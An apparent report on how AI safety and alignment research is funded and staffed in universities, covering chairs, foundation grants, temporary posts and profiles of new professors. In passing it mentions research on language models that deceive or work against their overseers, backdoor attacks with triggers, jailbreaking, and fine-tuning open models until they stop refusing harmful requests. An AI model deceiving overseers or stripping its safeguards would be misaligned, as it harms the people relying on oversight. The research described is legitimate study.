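A non-exhaustive search found no endowed chair with "AI safety" or "alignment" in its title. The closest match may be another pair of chairs at Toronto. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) reports that Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, whom the institute describes as renowned experts in AI safety, became Schwartz Reisman Chairs in Technology and Society in July 2024.

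Grosse and Duvenaud were already associate professors of computer science when they received these five-year chairs, so the chairs did not create new faculty positions. The previous holder was Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the next could come from another field, such as history. For now, a gift for "technology and society" supports two safety researchers, whom a search limited to chairs with "safety" in the title would miss.

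### Public money

Grosse and Duvenaud are also Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, as is Sheila McIlraith, a Toronto computer scientist who works on alignment. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the scheme with federal money. A chair is more like a research award than a job, since all three have their professorships in the university's computer science department. The scheme's title refers only to AI, so counting the chairs would not show how many holders work on safety.

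David Lie, a computer security expert who directs the Schwartz Reisman Institute, holds a chair in Secure and Reliable Systems through another federal scheme, the Canada Research Chairs. Like the job advertisements, the chair's title mentions security but not alignment.

Public money has also helped start permanent posts. Nottingham's professor of responsible AI spends the first three years on research within a publicly funded national programme. Binghamton's 2025 professorship of trustworthy AI has "EIP" in its title, which probably refers to New York's Empire Innovation Program, a state scheme for recruiting established researchers to public universities. In both cases the government supported a broad research area or recruitment scheme, and the university chose each post's subject.

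### Foundations that worry about AI risk

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded academic work on the risks of advanced AI for at least ten years. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant of about $5.6 million over five years to launch a research centre. Stuart Russell, who was to lead the centre, already had a named professorship at Berkeley, and the other researchers Open Philanthropy listed were also professors.

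Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for paying for a centre. It expected the centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. Its staff were studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and the successful efforts often seemed to include new academic centres. They also trusted Russell, whom they considered more focused on these risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority they knew of.

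They gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

The later grants bought students, computing and time:

- **Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley.** Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019) lists $1,111,000 over three years, which allowed Steinhardt to fund students. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) adds $2,587,634 over three years for computing.
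- **Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, University of Texas at Austin.** Good Ventures lists $885,000 over two years for safety research and for building up the field.
- **Lionel Levine, Cornell.** Open Philanthropy recommended $342,645 for research on alignment and safety.
- **Anqi Liu, Johns Hopkins.** Good Ventures lists $94,600 for a retreat with doctoral students and for course buyouts, in which a funder pays the university to relieve a professor of teaching. The aim was to give Liu time to explore and prepare for safety work.

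Together with the Berkeley centre, these grants come to about $10.6 million. As an endowment, that money would pay about $423,000 a year at 4%, enough for three Harvey Mudd salaries and very little research. Liu's grant shows how cheap it can be to interest an existing professor in safety, because the university already pays the salary and the foundation only has to pay for the time. But the professor can leave safety research when the grant ends.

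Other funders work in a similar way. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) lists current calls from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offering $5 million or more for research on trustworthy AI and up to $1 million for detecting deception inside language models. Ohio State's faculty had already won about $590,000 from Schmidt Sciences for safety research and more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving. Grosse also has a two-year Schmidt Sciences fellowship, according to the University of Toronto's *Roger Grosse and Florian Shkurti awarded fellowships from Schmidt Sciences*.

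None of these grants appears to have created a faculty line, but funders of this kind have made many others, and some of those could have. The closest example is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety research with a budget of roughly $40 million. It offered start-up money for new professors and for people still looking for a faculty job.

Outside money could influence whom a department hires, because a start-up package can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a candidate who brings funding is cheaper to appoint. The department still needs a faculty line and has to want the candidate.

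Foundation money can also be worth less to a university than the same amount from the government, because foundations may pay less towards overheads such as buildings and administration. Open Philanthropy's *Course Development Grants*, which can pay for summer salaries and teaching relief, cover overheads only up to 10% of direct costs. Federal grants have traditionally covered much more.

Open Philanthropy doesn't explain why it gives grants instead of endowing professorships, but it may want the money spent sooner because it believes the next decade will be decisive. The 2025 call notes that many AI researchers and developers expect human-level AI within a decade. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would spend only about 40% of the original gift in that time.

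A funder can create a position for less than the cost of an endowment by paying for only the first three years, as a foundation did for York's 2025 lectureship in AI safety. At $125,000 a year, three years of salary cost $375,000, about an eighth of the $3.1 million needed to endow the same salary. A foundation could start eight posts for the price of one endowed chair if it found eight departments willing to take over the salaries. Finding those departments may be the hard part, since few have a group that would argue for hiring a safety researcher.

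### Do donors steer the research?

Saxena was executive chairman of CognitiveScale, which sold AI products, when he endowed Michigan State's chair in responsible AI. The company also offered the university expertise, technical support and internships. If the professor published a finding that CognitiveScale's products treated people unfairly, students could lose their internships. There is no sign that this happened, but the risk would have given the professor a reason to study another company instead.

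The Hinton Chair raises the same question, because Google makes some of the models a safety researcher would want to examine. In Binghamton University's announcement, Governor Kathy Hochul calls the university's centre an "independent arm of research" that will help ensure AI serves the public. But the student newspaper Pipe Dream reports that the centre is part of Empire AI, New York's public computing project, and that Secunda chairs the project. A researcher there who criticised Empire AI would be criticising the main donor's own work.

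Companies can have influence without endowing a position. Grosse and Duvenaud were both working with Anthropic when they received their chairs, and in January 2026 Grosse was still dividing his time between Toronto and the company's alignment team. This work gives them experience with models that few academics can study closely, but two of the university's leading safety experts have therefore had professional ties to a company whose safety they might otherwise assess from outside.

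Foundations that care about safety steer research more openly. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy divides the subject into 21 areas and marks eight as favourites and three as hard to get funded. The favourites include tests of whether people could keep control of a model that was working against them. The three discouraged areas are more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy admits that the list leans towards what its own evaluators know about. An assistant professor with students to pay and a tenure decision ahead has reason to take these preferences into account, even if a discouraged idea seems more promising.

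Some people have the opposite worry, that a donor who endows a chair will have too little influence over the work. A commenter called Steven, writing below the online essay *The role of academia in AI Safety*, suspects that universities would take money for a professorship in the safety of advanced AI, "spend it on whatever their professors would have been doing anyway", and add the donor's words to their press releases. Steven thinks a funder can much more easily judge a particular project by someone like Russell or Steinhardt. The group hires at Utah offer some support for Steven's suspicion about universities, since several of the new professors in "responsible AI" would have suited a programme with a different name. The Schwartz Reisman chairs suggest otherwise, because the university chose two safety researchers although the chairs' title didn't require it.

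Universities say little about donor influence when they announce gifts. Chicago's president, Paul Alivisatos, praised the Mansuetos for believing in an approach that values "intellectual freedom", but this praise doesn't restrict what the donors may do. Toronto's announcement cites Hinton's view that breakthroughs come from people working on what excites them. Neither university explains who chooses the professors or whether the donors have any say.

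Universities could make the stronger argument that the donor of an endowment has little leverage over a professor once the money is handed over and the professor has tenure. A professor who depends on grants has to satisfy the funder again every two or three years. The argument is weaker for Binghamton's centre, which may need another gift when the $30 million runs out. It is also weaker for the Schwartz Reisman chairs, which end after five years, although their holders would keep their professorships.

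## How many safety-named academic jobs are permanent?

Most university jobs with "AI safety" or "alignment" in the title are temporary. Searches of one British job board for the 2025–26 season found seven advertisements with such titles, and only York's 2026 lectureship was permanent. The other six were fixed-term research jobs.

### What the temporary jobs involve

Some of these jobs pay about as well as a professorship. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offered $124,200 to $156,000 for a year of AI safety research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy helped launch in 2016. Harvey Mudd pays an assistant professor a similar salary, though for nine months' work. The Berkeley researcher leads several projects, sets research directions and mentors doctoral students, much as a professor does. But the job continues past the first year only if the researcher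 performs well and the centre still has the money.

Berkeley also ruled out sponsoring a new H-1B work visa for someone abroad if it would have to pay the $100,000 federal fee. For a one-year job, that fee would have been 64% to 81% of the salary.

King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow (technical AI safety)* (2026) runs until the end of October 2027 and pays £45,031 to £63,350 a year. Someone who started in May 2026 would have 18 months in the job. The researcher will develop probes, which read a language model's internal activity for signs of deception or other bad intentions. A probe that works in the laboratory may fail when someone tries to fool it, so the project aims for mathematical guarantees of reliability.

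Another King's College London job, *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026), is for a theorist. Mechanism design is the study of rules that give self-interested participants a reason to behave as the designer wants. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than they think the item is worth. The researcher will look for rules that would work on AI agents, which are not perfectly rational. The job pays up to £52,514 and has no teaching duties, which leaves more time for proofs, but the researcher may have little teaching experience to show when applying for lectureships.

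Oxford's jobs are shorter. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning* (2026) offers a one-year post paying £39,424 to £47,779. The work covers interpretability, safety and alignment, and includes collaborating with policymakers. The university's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) requires only a master's degree and pays less than £40,000. Its subjects include alignment and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules).

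The University of York has some of the longest fixed-term contracts. It advertised a senior research fellowship of up to 36 months to lead work on safety cases and help supervise doctoral students. York's more junior research posts and its permanent lectureship both pay up to £56,535, so a research fellow near the top of the scale could become a lecturer without a pay rise but with much more job security.

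Some temporary researchers also help raise further funding. The careers site of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, listed a fixed-term postdoctoral job in the safety and alignment of language models whose duties included contributing to grant proposals.

### One job board, one season

The count covers advertisements on jobs.ac.uk, a British academic job board, from September 2025 to August 2026. It includes those with "AI safety", "safe AI", "AI alignment" or a slight variation in the title, such as "Mechanism Design for AI Alignment". The advertisements came from web searches, not the board's full archive, so there were probably others.

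The list also includes King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow (Technical AI Safety)* (2025) and two 2026 jobs at the University of York, *Safe AI Foundation Models* and *Research Associate/Research Fellow in Safe AI Systems*.

| Date | University | Job | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | King's | Postdoctoral, technical AI safety | Fixed-term |
| February 2026 | King's | Postdoctoral, AI alignment | Fixed-term |
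| March 2026 | King's | Postdoctoral, technical AI safety | Fixed-term |
| April 2026 | York | Research associate or fellow, safe AI foundation models | Fixed-term |
| June 2026 | York | Lecturer in AI safety | Permanent |
| July 2026 | York | Research associate or fellow, safe AI systems | Fixed-term |
| August 2026 | Oxford | Research assistant, AI safety | Fixed-term |

Six of the seven advertisements are for fixed-term jobs and one is for a permanent job. The October and March advertisements from King's are for work on the same grant and probably for the same job, which would reduce the number of fixed-term jobs to five. All seven advertisements come from three universities, so one more lectureship would have changed the ratio a lot.

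The rules miss some temporary jobs. Imperial College London's *Research Associate* (2026) is for research on safe reinforcement learning, but the title doesn't mention it. University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026), a one-year post, appeared on 2 September, two days after the cutoff. Oxford's one-year machine learning job is also missing because of its title. The job board lists that job's contract type as "Permanent", so anyone who relied on the board's labels would count it as permanent, which is a worse mistake than leaving it out.

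Permanent jobs are easier to find under other names. In the same season, Bath advertised a permanent post that included AI security, Manchester one in AI trust and security, UEA one in cyber security and trustworthy AI, and Surrey one that included trustworthy machine learning. These examples came from searches for permanent jobs, so they don't show what share of jobs under these broader labels are permanent. Still, the British jobs that name alignment are all temporary, and the only permanent job in the count is in safety engineering.

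### Are other AI jobs any more secure?

There isn't enough data to tell. *Jobs in AI*, the board's page for the subject, listed 223 jobs at one point in 2026, but that total doesn't separate permanent jobs from temporary ones.

Job titles allow a rough comparison, because British lectureships are usually permanent and research posts usually aren't. Of 25 listings on the same board over three days in late September, nine had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. Three of those nine were lectureships, compared with one in seven of the safety jobs. But with so few jobs, if safety jobs were just as likely to be permanent as other AI jobs, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 40% of the time.

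Counting advertisements also makes permanent jobs look rarer than they are, because universities have to advertise temporary jobs much more often. Suppose British universities fill six 18-month jobs and one permanent job in AI safety every year. After three years they would employ nine temporary researchers and three lecturers. After 20 years they would still employ nine temporary researchers, but also 20 lecturers if none had left. Safety hiring is too new for this to have happened, but a field that advertises six temporary jobs for every permanent one could eventually have mostly permanent staff.

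### Why grants produce temporary jobs

A research grant usually lasts two to four years. Suppose a professor wins a three-year grant to study deception in language models, and the budget includes one researcher's salary. Filling the job might take six months, which leaves a contract of two and a half years. To keep the researcher after that, the professor needs another grant, and the next funder may want to support something else. The university can offer a permanent job only if it is willing to pay the salary when there is no grant.

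A permanent post is a much bigger financial commitment than a three-year one. The midpoint of the salary range for York's permanent lectureship is about £51,000. At that salary, three years cost about £154,000 and 30 years cost about £1.5 million, before pensions and pay rises. Universities can make this commitment because they have regular income such as tuition fees, which is one reason lecturers have to teach.

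The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in Ethics and Safety of Artificial Intelligence Systems* was for a project on how local councils use AI, funded by EPSRC, Britain's public funder for engineering and the physical sciences. The post had funding for only nine months at first. The University of Manchester (2025) offered 18 months on a hardware safety project funded by ARIA, a government research agency that also funds the Imperial job. The University of Southampton's *Research Fellow in Responsible AI Translation* (2026) and the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security (Early Career Fellowship)* (2026) also depend on outside money.

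| Job | Source of money | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge, AI ethics and safety | EPSRC, through the AI Safety Institute | 9 months at first |
| Manchester, hardware-level AI safety | ARIA | 18 months |
| King's, technical AI safety | Open Philanthropy | About 18 months |
| King's, AI alignment | EPSRC | At least 18 months |
| Imperial, safe reinforcement learning | ARIA | Up to about 20 months |
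| Southampton, responsible AI | Responsible AI UK, a public programme | 20 months |
| Oxford, AI security | Schmidt Sciences | 24 months |

Several of these contracts could be extended, but nobody has promised the money. Government and philanthropic funders pay for contracts of similar length, so the safety foundations don't seem unusually reluctant to fund long ones.

Grants only partly explain why postdoctoral jobs are temporary. Manchester is spending £4.73 million of its own money on AI trust and security, and it planned six postdoctoral posts alongside the six permanent ones. Universities treat postdoctoral research as a stage of training, so they would probably keep most of these jobs temporary even if they had more money of their own.

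### From fellowship to lectureship at York

The University of York used short-term money to create a permanent lectureship in 2025. A foundation pays for the first three years, which are a research fellowship. York asked applicants to present a plan for one of three subjects: the safety of large language models, the safety of robots and other AI with a physical body, or safety and security together.

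York gave the post to Jing Xu, who will become a full lecturer in 2029 (interview with Xu in Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Meet our new researcher*, 3 July 2026). That is a year later than York had advertised, presumably because Xu started later than planned. She can begin teaching before 2029 if she and the department agree.

Xu was previously a postdoctoral researcher at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Her doctorate was on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model during training so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. At York she plans to study attacks on groups of AI agents that share tools and memories. She also wants to find out whether sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users too readily, is related to how easily people can jailbreak them.

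York's advertisement asked for publications spanning AI and safety analysis. In her interview, Xu lists attacks, defences and privacy as her specialities, and mentions safety analysis only when describing the centre's mission. She may have experience she didn't mention in the interview, or York may have been flexible about this requirement, perhaps because her background clearly suits work on both safety and security. It may therefore be worth applying for such a post without meeting every listed requirement. Her appointment is also consistent with the advertisements, in which security is the most common subject.

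York advertised its 2026 lectureship in AI safety three days before the centre introduced Xu. The lectureship is an additional job, not a second attempt to fill the one advertised a year earlier with nearly the same requirements, and it has no fellowship stage.

This arrangement would be hard to copy widely. The centre is a £10 million partnership between York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. The University of York's *Research Associate/Fellow in Safety and Security of AI* (2025) gives the size of the centre's research team as around 70 people, including doctoral students. A department with one safety researcher would find it harder to promise in 2025 that it would still want a second in 2028.

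### Future professors or borrowed money?

On an optimistic view, the temporary jobs are creating a pool of future professors. A third of new assistant professors in North American computing now have postdoctoral experience, and Xu went straight from a postdoctoral job to one that leads to a lectureship. The Berkeley researcher and the senior fellow at York get practice at leading projects and supervising students, which hiring committees value. If departments decide in 2028 to hire alignment researchers, these jobs will have produced some candidates.

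The pool is smaller than the number of advertisements suggests, though. Oxford's research assistant post doesn't require a doctorate, and someone without one would probably have to spend several years getting it before applying for a lectureship. Others may leave for companies that can offer permanent contracts and far more computing power. Those who stay will also compete with people who haven't held safety-named posts. York's first fellowship of this kind went to Xu, whose previous job, at CISPA, was in security and privacy.

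Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the British government pay for most of the temporary jobs whose funding is known. This gives some support to the pessimistic view that universities want safety researchers only if someone else pays for them. The government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, helped choose or fund the alignment job at King's, the Cambridge job and Queen Mary University of London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Work for AI Safety* (2025). If these funders lost interest, many of the jobs would disappear within about two years.

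Grants also pay for postdoctoral researchers in established fields such as physics and biology, so temporary safety jobs are poor evidence that universities are reluctant to support safety research. The shortage of permanent jobs named for safety is better evidence, particularly for alignment, but safety researchers can also get permanent lectureships that don't name a subject.

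## Do researchers known for safety work get hired as professors?

Since 2021, MIT, Toronto, Montréal and Harvard have each hired at least one professor known for work on AI safety or alignment, usually under a title that mentions neither. But nobody has counted the safety researchers who applied and got no offers, so it isn't clear whether working on safety helps or hurts a candidate.

### Six professors

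The six people in the table became professors, or moved to a new professorship, between roughly 2021 and 2026. All of them work on AI safety or alignment, according to themselves or their employers. Dates marked "about" are estimates.

| Person | Post | Start | Field, as described around that time | Safety label in the title? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, electrical engineering and computer science, MIT | 2021 | Value alignment, robotics | No |
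| David Krueger | Assistant professor, Cambridge | By January 2023 | Deep learning, existential safety | No |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, computer science and operations research, Montréal | About 2024 | Alignment, safety and ethics | Yes, "responsible AI" |
| Gillian Hadfield | Distinguished professor, government and computer science, Johns Hopkins | About 2024 | Law and regulation for AI, human norms | Yes, "AI alignment" |
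| Zhijing Jin | Assistant professor, computer science, Toronto | 2025 | Causal methods for language processing, AI safety | No |
| Stephen Casper | Assistant professor, public policy, Harvard | 2026 | Safeguards, evaluations, risk management | No |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Assistant professor, philosophy, Carnegie Mellon | Unclear | Risk governance, value alignment | No |

These are examples, not a full count. They leave out people known mainly for security research, such as Florian Tramèr at ETH Zürich, and people who lead groups at research institutes, such as Maksym Andriushchenko in Tübingen. Including security researchers would probably make the list much longer, since security is the most common subtopic in the job advertisements.

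The table also leaves out Yaman Yu, whom the University of Washington's Information School has hired as an assistant professor. *New professor seeks to make AI safer for youth* (Loerch, 2026) describes Yu's research on protecting teenagers and other at-risk users online. Internet companies use "safety" in this sense, but a count based on headlines would group Yu with people who study whether models deceive their developers.

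Krueger appears twice in the table because he moved from Cambridge to Montréal, and Hadfield moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins. Such moves show that a second university wanted the person, but they don't increase the number of safety professors. The table also leaves out professors who turned to safety after a university had hired them for something else. A foundation paid Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins to explore making that change.

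Only three of the six have their main post in a computing department. Hadfield's post is shared with a school of government, Casper's is in a policy school, and Kasirzadeh's is in philosophy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight* mentions that Kasirzadeh also has a courtesy appointment in a software department. A survey of computer science hiring would miss Casper, even though his doctorate is in computer science.

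### Were the posts designated?

Krueger's job in Montréal was probably designated for work that includes AI safety. In December 2023, Lacoste-Julien (2023), a professor there, posted *Three faculty positions at Université de Montréal & Mila* to a machine learning mailing list. One position was for someone to contribute to a research programme on robust, reasoning and responsible AI (R3AI), "which includes research in AI safety, robust control ...". The person hired could be eligible for a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

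Krueger's position fits the advertised posts. *David Krueger*, a biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gives his title as Assistant Professor in Robust, Reasoning, and Responsible AI. He also holds the CIFAR chair, according to *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, an announcement from Mila, the Montréal AI institute to which the advertised posts could be attached.

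He could have come by another route, because the programme is large. *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025), from the Montréal research consortium IVADO, describes a new cohort of more than 40 people at five Quebec institutions, recruited or supported with federal money as part of R3AI. Many of them may not work on safety, since a specialist in probabilistic machine learning would also have met the 2023 description. R3AI did bring in at least one prominent alignment researcher, but its label is a poor guide to what the other professors in the programme study.

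Hadfield has a much more specific title. She is the Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance, according to *AI Policy Researcher*, a Johns Hopkins advertisement for a job working with her. Named chairs generally don't have "safety" or "alignment" in their titles. The university probably chose the title to suit her, because she already had an international reputation for this work. Johns Hopkins was willing to put "alignment" in a senior title, but if it chose the title for her, nobody else had the chance to apply for the chair.

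There is no sign that the other four people were hired through designated searches. Their searches may still have been limited to one subject, because a department can advertise a narrow search under a general title. In 2026, Shapira, who hosts a podcast on the dangers of AI, introduced Casper's job as "a new tenure-track assistant professorship in public policy". "New" could mean that Harvard created a post for AI policy, or just that the job was new to Casper.

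Still, most of the four were probably hired through fairly broad searches. In the autumn of 2022, Wills listed the topics that departments had advertised, and safety and alignment were not among them. MIT had hired Hadfield-Menell more than a year earlier. Measuring the hiring of safety researchers by searching for titles with a safety label would miss four of these six people, including Hadfield-Menell.

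### How they described their work

MIT School of Engineering's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a short 2021 notice of his appointment, gives his research focus as the value alignment problem. It also mentions practical robotics and planning a robot's tasks and movements, so a colleague with no interest in alignment could still have seen him as a strong roboticist.

He also received a career development chair, a temporary title for junior professors, named after two donors. MIT EECS's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships* describes his aim as building AI that accounts for uncertainty about its objective. For example, a robot tidying a desk may not know whether a pile of papers is rubbish. If it is certain that only a clear desk matters, it will throw the papers away, but if it is unsure what its owner wants, it has a reason to ask first. A hiring committee can judge this as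 ordinary research on decision-making under uncertainty, whether or not its members worry about superintelligence.

MIT has since promoted him to associate professor. Boston University's speaker biography, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, gives that rank and describes his field simply as AI alignment. He may not have tenure, because MIT can promote people to associate professor before deciding on it.

Jin's descriptions vary more. *Zhijing Jin will become Assistant Professor at the University of Toronto* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2024) announced the appointment a year before she started. In *New faculty spotlight*, an interview published by her new department at the University of Toronto, she describes teaching AI systems to reason about cause and effect so that they make judgments "based on sound logic and less bias". She also says she is passionate about AI safety, which she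 explains as developing language models responsibly, and doesn't mention catastrophe.

Jin does cite "potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment" as a reason for working on safety in a recent statement on *Zhijing Jin*, a page on the Future of Life Institute's website. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, had funded her doctorate. She may have adapted her message to each audience, or her views may have changed after she took the job.

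An older description of her work on the same page, from when she was a student, presents the robustness and explainability of language models as part of "inner alignment" and getting them to follow human values as part of "outer alignment". Alignment researchers use "outer alignment" for giving a model the right goal in training and "inner alignment" for ensuring that it adopts that goal. So Jin could describe much the same research in the usual language-processing terms for a computer science department and in alignment terms for a safety funder. Neither description need be misleading, because the methods are the same.

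Casper works on attacks in which someone tampers with a model's internal state or weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anyone can download it and train it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Casper tests how easily this can be done and looks for safeguards that withstand it. Security researchers have studied attacks and defences for decades, so they don't need a theory of alignment to assess his results.

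In April 2026 Casper presented this research to Maryland's computer science department. The abstract of his talk, *Making Robust AI Safeguards Run Deep* (Casper, 2026), starts with developers' own warnings about cyber, chemical and biological risks, then covers technical tools for protecting open models. It doesn't mention alignment or human extinction. This seems to have been an ordinary departmental talk, not a job talk, but it shows how he presents his work to computer scientists.

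On Shapira's podcast the same year, Casper put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10% and called preventing existential risk our biggest priority. He also wants researchers to stop trying to align superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he worries more about a few companies holding too much power. Harvard's decision to hire a prominent safety researcher like Casper is good evidence that universities want people who work on AI risk. It doesn't show that they want alignment researchers, because he opposes a central part of alignment research.

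### How academics react to extreme risks

The accounts below are anecdotes from people who succeeded. Someone who left academia because a committee found their concerns absurd might describe the same departments very differently.

Krueger has been the most open of the six about human extinction. While he was at Cambridge, he wrote on the Future of Life Institute's page *David Krueger* that the primary goal of his work was "to increase AI existential safety". Montréal then hired him, and Mila said in announcing his chair that his research helps reduce the risk of human extinction. Mila is unusually receptive to this view because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, has warned of the same danger.

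Even so, Krueger told the online publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment, and the people who worry about existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher who was about to become a professor at Boston University, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Both comments appear in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the safety research that the publication covers.

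Saphra also told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students for it. Departments may respond by hiring safety researchers, but their current professors can also switch to the subject. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisers had pushed some language-processing researchers towards mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its answers. A department whose professors have made this switch may think it already covers the subject.

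In Casper's experience, some people who hear his estimate of 5% to 10% consider him a total doomer, while others consider him one of the least worried people in the room. An applicant who meets twenty professors in two days could easily encounter both reactions, which may be one reason to discuss safeguards in interviews and save the estimate for informal conversation.

Part of the problem may be where safety researchers publish. Many post their work on the online forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Krueger wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three main reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences: they were already working with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy. These reasons may be sensible for someone at a nonprofit who wants quick results. But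 a hiring committee would have trouble judging a candidate whose best work is a series of forum posts, particularly if the committee needs letters from professors who have never read them.

The people in the table did not have this problem. The University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin* credits Jin with more than 80 papers, many of them at leading conferences. Shapira introduced Casper with 61 papers, about 5,000 citations and an h-index of 28, meaning that 28 of his papers have at least 28 citations each. These are remarkable records for early-career researchers. They suggest that safety researchers can get hired if they also excel by the profession's ordinary standards, but we can learn little from them about the prospects of a safety researcher with an average record.

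None of these accounts comes from a committee member explaining why a department chose or rejected a safety researcher. That would be more useful than another interview with a successful candidate, though committees have good legal reasons to keep their discussions private.

### Why a list of hires can't give a success rate

To know how well safety researchers do, we would need to know how many applied. The numbers in this table are invented.

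| | Few applicants | Many applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researchers who applied | 40 | 200 |
| Safety researchers hired | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 25% | 5% |
| Applicants who got no job | 30 | 190 |
| Compared with other AI applicants, if 10% of them succeed | 2.5 times as successful | Half as successful |

A list of the ten people hired would be the same in both cases. In the first, safety researchers do better than their competitors, so a student might reasonably take up the subject to improve their chances of being hired. In the second, 190 people were not hired, and the student should probably be worried.

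Knowing the number of applications wouldn't be enough, because each person sends many. In *Note from my 2024-2025 academic job search*, Asai (2025) describes applying to about 20 universities, sometimes to more than one department at the same university. If everyone in the invented example applied to 20 departments, the 40 applicants would send 800 applications and the 200 would send 4,000. A department that received 30 applications from safety researchers might overestimate the number of candidates in the field, because most of the 30 would have applied to many other departments too.

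Relying on researchers' current labels can also distort the hiring rate. Suppose five of the ten people hired described their work as robustness when they applied and started calling it safety after they got the job. Someone checking their websites today would count ten successes, but only five applied as safety researchers. If 40 applicants called their work safety when they applied, the true success rate would be 12.5%, close to the 10% for everyone else.

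Even an accurate hiring rate could mislead if safety applicants and other applicants differ in more than their research area. If most safety applicants come from Berkeley, MIT and ETH Zürich, they should do better than the average applicant whatever they study. A fair comparison would match people with similar publications, universities and recommendation letters. Departments have the information to do this. CRA could ask them to report how many applicants and hires they had in each research area, but its survey would first need a category for safety.

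Fellowship lists are a rough substitute because they name people before anyone knows how their careers will turn out. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow in AI existential safety from almost 100 applications, according to its *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022). The institute's *PhD Fellows* lists Jin and Casper in that year's class, so at least two of the eight PhD fellows were professors four years later.

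Two out of eight would be an impressive rate for any group of doctoral students, but with so few people, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. A panel of 25 leading academics also selected the fellows, presumably in part for qualities that hiring committees look for. The number may still rise, because the fellowship lasts five years and students who began their doctorates in 2022 could have funding until 2027. Some of the other six may never have wanted to be professors, so two out of eight is not a success rate for job applicants.

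Following several classes of fellows for ten years would give a much better answer, and would also show where the fellows who didn't become professors went. Adam Gleave, for example, was in the Open Philanthropy AI fellowship's 2022 class while finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. He founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research. A list of new professors would omit him, along with everyone who tried for a faculty job and failed.

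### Where people with computing doctorates go

Most people who receive computing doctorates in the United States go to industry. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, a chapter of the 2025 Taulbee Survey, covers 2,093 recipients.

| First job | People | Share of those whose job is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 935 | 61.7% |
| Academia | 488 | 32.2% |
| Government | 44 | 2.9% |
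| Other or self-employed | 37 | 2.4% |
| Unemployed | 11 | 0.7% |
| Unknown | 578 | |

If all 578 people in the unknown group went to industry, industry's share would be 72%, and if none did, it would be 45%. The table also covers every computing subject, so AI researchers may be more likely to choose industry than these figures suggest, and safety researchers could differ from AI researchers as a whole.

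Industry's share has hardly changed since the AI boom began. Among departments that have reported every year, it was 60.4% in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025, though it dipped to 54.8% in 2024, when academia's share peaked at 40.1%. Most people with computing doctorates have long gone into industry, and the recent salaries at AI companies have not yet caused an obvious shift from academia to industry across the field as a whole.

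Few of those who stay in academia become professors straight after their doctorate. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* gives the previous positions of 218 assistant professors hired in 2025. Of these, 38% came from a postdoctoral job, 34% from another school and 17% straight from a doctorate. Amato and colleagues put the last group at 30% for 2024, so direct hiring may be falling quickly, although some of the drop could come from differences in which departments responded.

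By subtraction, the remaining 11% or so came from industry, so a safety researcher who joins a company can still become a professor later. They would need to keep publishing, however, and companies don't always allow it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

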